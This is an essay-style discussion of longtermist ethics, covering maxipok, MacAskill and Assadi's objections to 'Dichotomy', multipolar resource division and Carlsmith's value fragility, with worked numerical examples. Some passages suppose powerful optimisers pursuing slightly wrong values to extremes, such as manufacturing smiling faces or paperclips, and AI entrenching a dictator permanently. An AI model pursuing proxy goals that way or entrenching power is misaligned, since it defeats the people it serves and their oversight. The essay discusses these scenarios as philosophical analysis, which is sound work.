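Bostrom acknowledged that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful if their value varies continuously. MacAskill and Assadi call the stronger version of this idea Dichotomy. It holds that the possible values of the future form two clusters, one near zero and one very high, and that nothing we do can put the future anywhere else. If so, the only way to make a large difference is to move the future from the low cluster to the high one, which is roughly what maxipok recommends.

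One reason to believe Dichotomy is that good societies might keep improving until they are close to the best. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would do this. MacAskill and Assadi compare the idea to a planet's gravity, which captures an object that comes close enough and lets others escape. They object that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might deliberately avoid arguments that could change his mind. Extreme wealth wouldn't guarantee good choices either, because people who have satisfied all their selfish desires might spend the rest of their wealth on a mistaken ideal, such as endless temples to their favourite god.

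Bostrom's warning about evolution can also support Dichotomy. If competition always ended in a world without consciousness or joy, every multipolar future would fall into the low cluster, and the good futures would be those where a benevolent singleton had stopped the competition. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that evolutionary pressure would make one kind of society inevitable, since future people should understand the pressure and be able to coordinate against it. Their doubt is reasonable if the world's powers can still bargain, though less so if digital populations double in days.

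Value may instead have an upper limit that almost any decent future would approach. Many people would prefer a guaranteed future of a hundred billion happy people to a 0.1% chance of something far larger, which suggests they don't think value grows in proportion to resources. But Dichotomy follows only if the limit is low enough for most surviving futures to come near it and high enough that the present world hasn't already done so. MacAskill and Assadi also argue that badness has no similar limit, because ten times as many people in agony seems many times worse. Futures could then range from good to extremely bad, and there would be no reason to expect them to cluster.

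The remaining argument is that the best use of resources might be vastly better than any ordinary use. MacAskill and Assadi call the hypothetical best product "valorium". If valorium is more than a thousand times as valuable as what societies usually produce from the same resources, a future that makes something else is worth almost nothing by comparison. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which fits this argument. But pleasant feelings may increase only with the logarithm of what causes them, as the perception of light roughly does, and few people seem willing to risk death for a chance of maximum bliss. MacAskill and Assadi think nobody should be confident either way.

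### Why shared resources produce futures in between

Even if valorium exists, a divided world can produce some of it. Suppose ten powers each control a tenth of all resources, three of them make valorium, and the other seven make things worth a thousandth as much. The future achieves

3 × 0.1 + 7 × 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.30

of the best possible value. If four made valorium, it would achieve about 0.40. Under a single power, the answer would have been either 1 or 0.001. A multipolar world is therefore the clearest case in which the future need not be all or nothing.

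Small changes in how resources are divided can also be worth as much as large reductions in risk. Suppose humanity has a 97% chance of survival and a surviving future achieves 0.30 of the value of the best possible one, for an expected value of 0.291. Eliminating the 3% risk of extinction would add 0.009. Moving 1% of all resources to powers that make valorium would add 0.97 × 0.01, or 0.0097. The transfer is worth about as much as eliminating the risk, although it changes the future by far too little to count as preventing an existential catastrophe.

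This argument requires the division to last. MacAskill and Assadi think it could, particularly if groups settle different star systems. An attacker would have to cross enormous distances, and defenders could surround themselves with clouds of dust or threaten to destroy the resources the attacker wanted. Each group might keep its territory indefinitely, even against a much richer rival. AI could also enforce a constitution for a very long time, because it can make exact copies of itself and check its goals against stored versions. An early advantage could become permanent if, for example, a dictator used 10 years in power to secure another 20, and in that time got AI that could keep the regime in power for good.

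Secure territory would also help Bostrom's hobbyists, agents that spend some of their resources on things they value. If nobody could take their territory, they would not have to compete, and they could go on living well beside neighbours who did nothing but grow. But they would need to own something when the territory was divided. In the earlier growth example, the hobbyists' share of wealth fell from 99% to about 1% over 500 years, so an early division would have given them far more than a late one.

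Bostrom, however, expected that many powers would eventually become one. If one of them conquered the rest, a future that was heading for 0.30 would go to one extreme or the other, as Dichotomy predicts. A merger by treaty could be different, since the powers might agree to keep their shares or pursue a mixture of their aims. So whether divided resources undermine Dichotomy in the long run depends partly on how the division ends.

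A reader of *Beyond Existential Risk* thought that division might even support Dichotomy if there were enough groups. Suppose each group has an independent 30% chance of making valorium. With ten groups of equal size, the share that makes it could easily be 10% or 50%. With 10,000 groups, it would almost certainly be between 28% and 32%. Nearly all surviving futures would then have about the same value, and surviving until the division would matter most.

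The reader accepted that the objection doesn't apply to a small number of groups, and only a small number of companies and states are currently competing to build advanced AI. Even with many groups, the 30% could change. If most of them relied on AI advisers from the same few developers, a change in how those developers trained the advisers could shift the groups' choices all at once. Their choices would no longer be independent, so their differences would not average out.

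If value has a low upper limit, dividing resources among several groups could make a good future more likely. On the tanh(200r) curve, one group that controls 1% of resources and uses them well is enough to reach 96% of the maximum value. But MacAskill and Assadi point out that this holds only if the other groups don't produce great suffering. If one group ran vast numbers of miserable workers and the harm from suffering had no limit, the good done elsewhere could not make up for it.

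MacAskill and Assadi's other general reason for rejecting Dichotomy is uncertainty. Someone who gives a 50% chance to all-or-nothing futures and a 50% chance to futures spread evenly from worst to best should put substantial probability on futures in the middle. The exception is if the best futures would be far more valuable when Dichotomy is true, because that possibility would then dominate the expected value. MacAskill and Assadi distrust this argument, since the same reasoning would favour ever more extreme theories about how good the best futures are.

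### Replies in defence of maxipok

Bostrom described maxipok as a rule of thumb, so one case where it fails doesn't refute it. It should be judged by whether it gives better advice than the alternatives people would actually use. One reader made this objection and added that MacAskill and Assadi had not shown that trying to improve surviving futures would do better in practice. As an alternative, they propose working on any issue where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, such as the rights of digital beings or the governance of space. It isn't obvious that anyone can measure effects of this size, or even tell whether they are good or bad.

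Maxipok may also be easier for rivals to agree on. American, Chinese and Russian leaders could all support a measure that stops the world from ending, but they are much less likely to agree on which values should shape the future. This is a strong practical reason to keep the rule in a multipolar world, but it doesn't show that other improvements are worth less.

The same reader proposed a weaker version of Dichotomy. Many permanent changes that move the world away from the best outcomes might leave it less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. If most do, those changes are existential catastrophes, and someone following maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. A permanent dictatorship and a universal economy of mindless machines are plausible examples.

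This reply answers much of the criticism without assuming that every future is either wonderful or worthless. But the reader granted that it has exceptions, such as a universe that two civilisations share equally, with only one using its half well. If that civilisation would otherwise have used everything well, half the value is lost, which is a catastrophe with a 50% threshold but not with a 90% one. If it keeps 80% of the universe, only 20% of the value is lost. The weaker version is therefore most convincing when a single power takes over or competition pushes everyone to the same bad result, and least convincing when several powers keep their shares and their differences.

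### Slightly different values and shared power

The example of ten powers assumes that three of them use their resources in the best way. If even small errors in values ruin a future, perhaps none would. Joseph Carlsmith has examined this idea, called value fragility, which holds that when two agents' values differ slightly, a future that one of them optimises intensely will be worth very little by the other's standards.

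Suppose a power cares about happiness but measures it by how often people smile. It might fund hospitals and parks while its abilities are modest, but with extreme abilities it might find that the easiest way to get more smiles is to manufacture tiny smiling faces that feel no happiness. Two sets of values that lead to almost the same actions today could produce completely different worlds once powerful machines pursue them to the limit.

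Carlsmith asked whether it would help if many powers with slightly different values shared control. He noticed that people often feel it would, even if none of the powers has exactly their values, but he could not find a strong argument for this. In the pessimistic picture, the powers divide the universe and each optimises its own part. If one fills its part with paperclips, another with staples and a third with drawing pins, someone who values none of these gains nothing from the variety.

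One hope is that some power will have the right values by luck. Suppose that ten powers have equal shares, and that a power with slightly wrong values achieves only 1% of what it could. If all ten are slightly wrong, the future achieves 1%. If one is exactly right, it achieves

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 ≈ 0.11.

That is about eleven times better, but still a loss of 89%. And if values have to be exactly right, having ten powers doesn't make it very likely that one of them will have the right values. If the powers' values are only as wrong as ordinary people's are by one another's standards, and each power achieves 80%, the future achieves 80% whether or not any power's values are exactly right.

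Rivals might also keep one another from the most extreme kinds of optimisation, because a power that has to defend itself and trade with its neighbours may never be able to, for example, cover a galaxy in smiling faces. Carlsmith struggled to think of a convincing example of this improving the outcome, since each power would still do whatever best served its values in the circumstances. Bostrom's argument about evolution is another reason for doubt, as competition may push powers towards growth as relentlessly as any single optimiser.

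Carlsmith also considered that powers that constantly deal with one another might create something better than any of them would alone, as people in a city sometimes do. He thought this worth exploring but couldn't say why the result should be good by the standards of someone whose values none of them shared. The powers might also bargain their way to one combined set of aims and then act as a single agent. If those aims were slightly wrong, value fragility would apply to the group as it does to a single ruler.

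How much sharing power helps therefore depends on how hard the powers pursue their goals and how far apart their values are. The paperclip example makes fragility look inevitable partly because paperclips are so unlike anything people care about. Carlsmith contrasted it with AIs that try to be helpful, harmless and honest but have slightly distorted ideas of what these mean. If such AIs pursue their goals in moderation, they may behave much as people would want, whether one or a hundred of them hold power.
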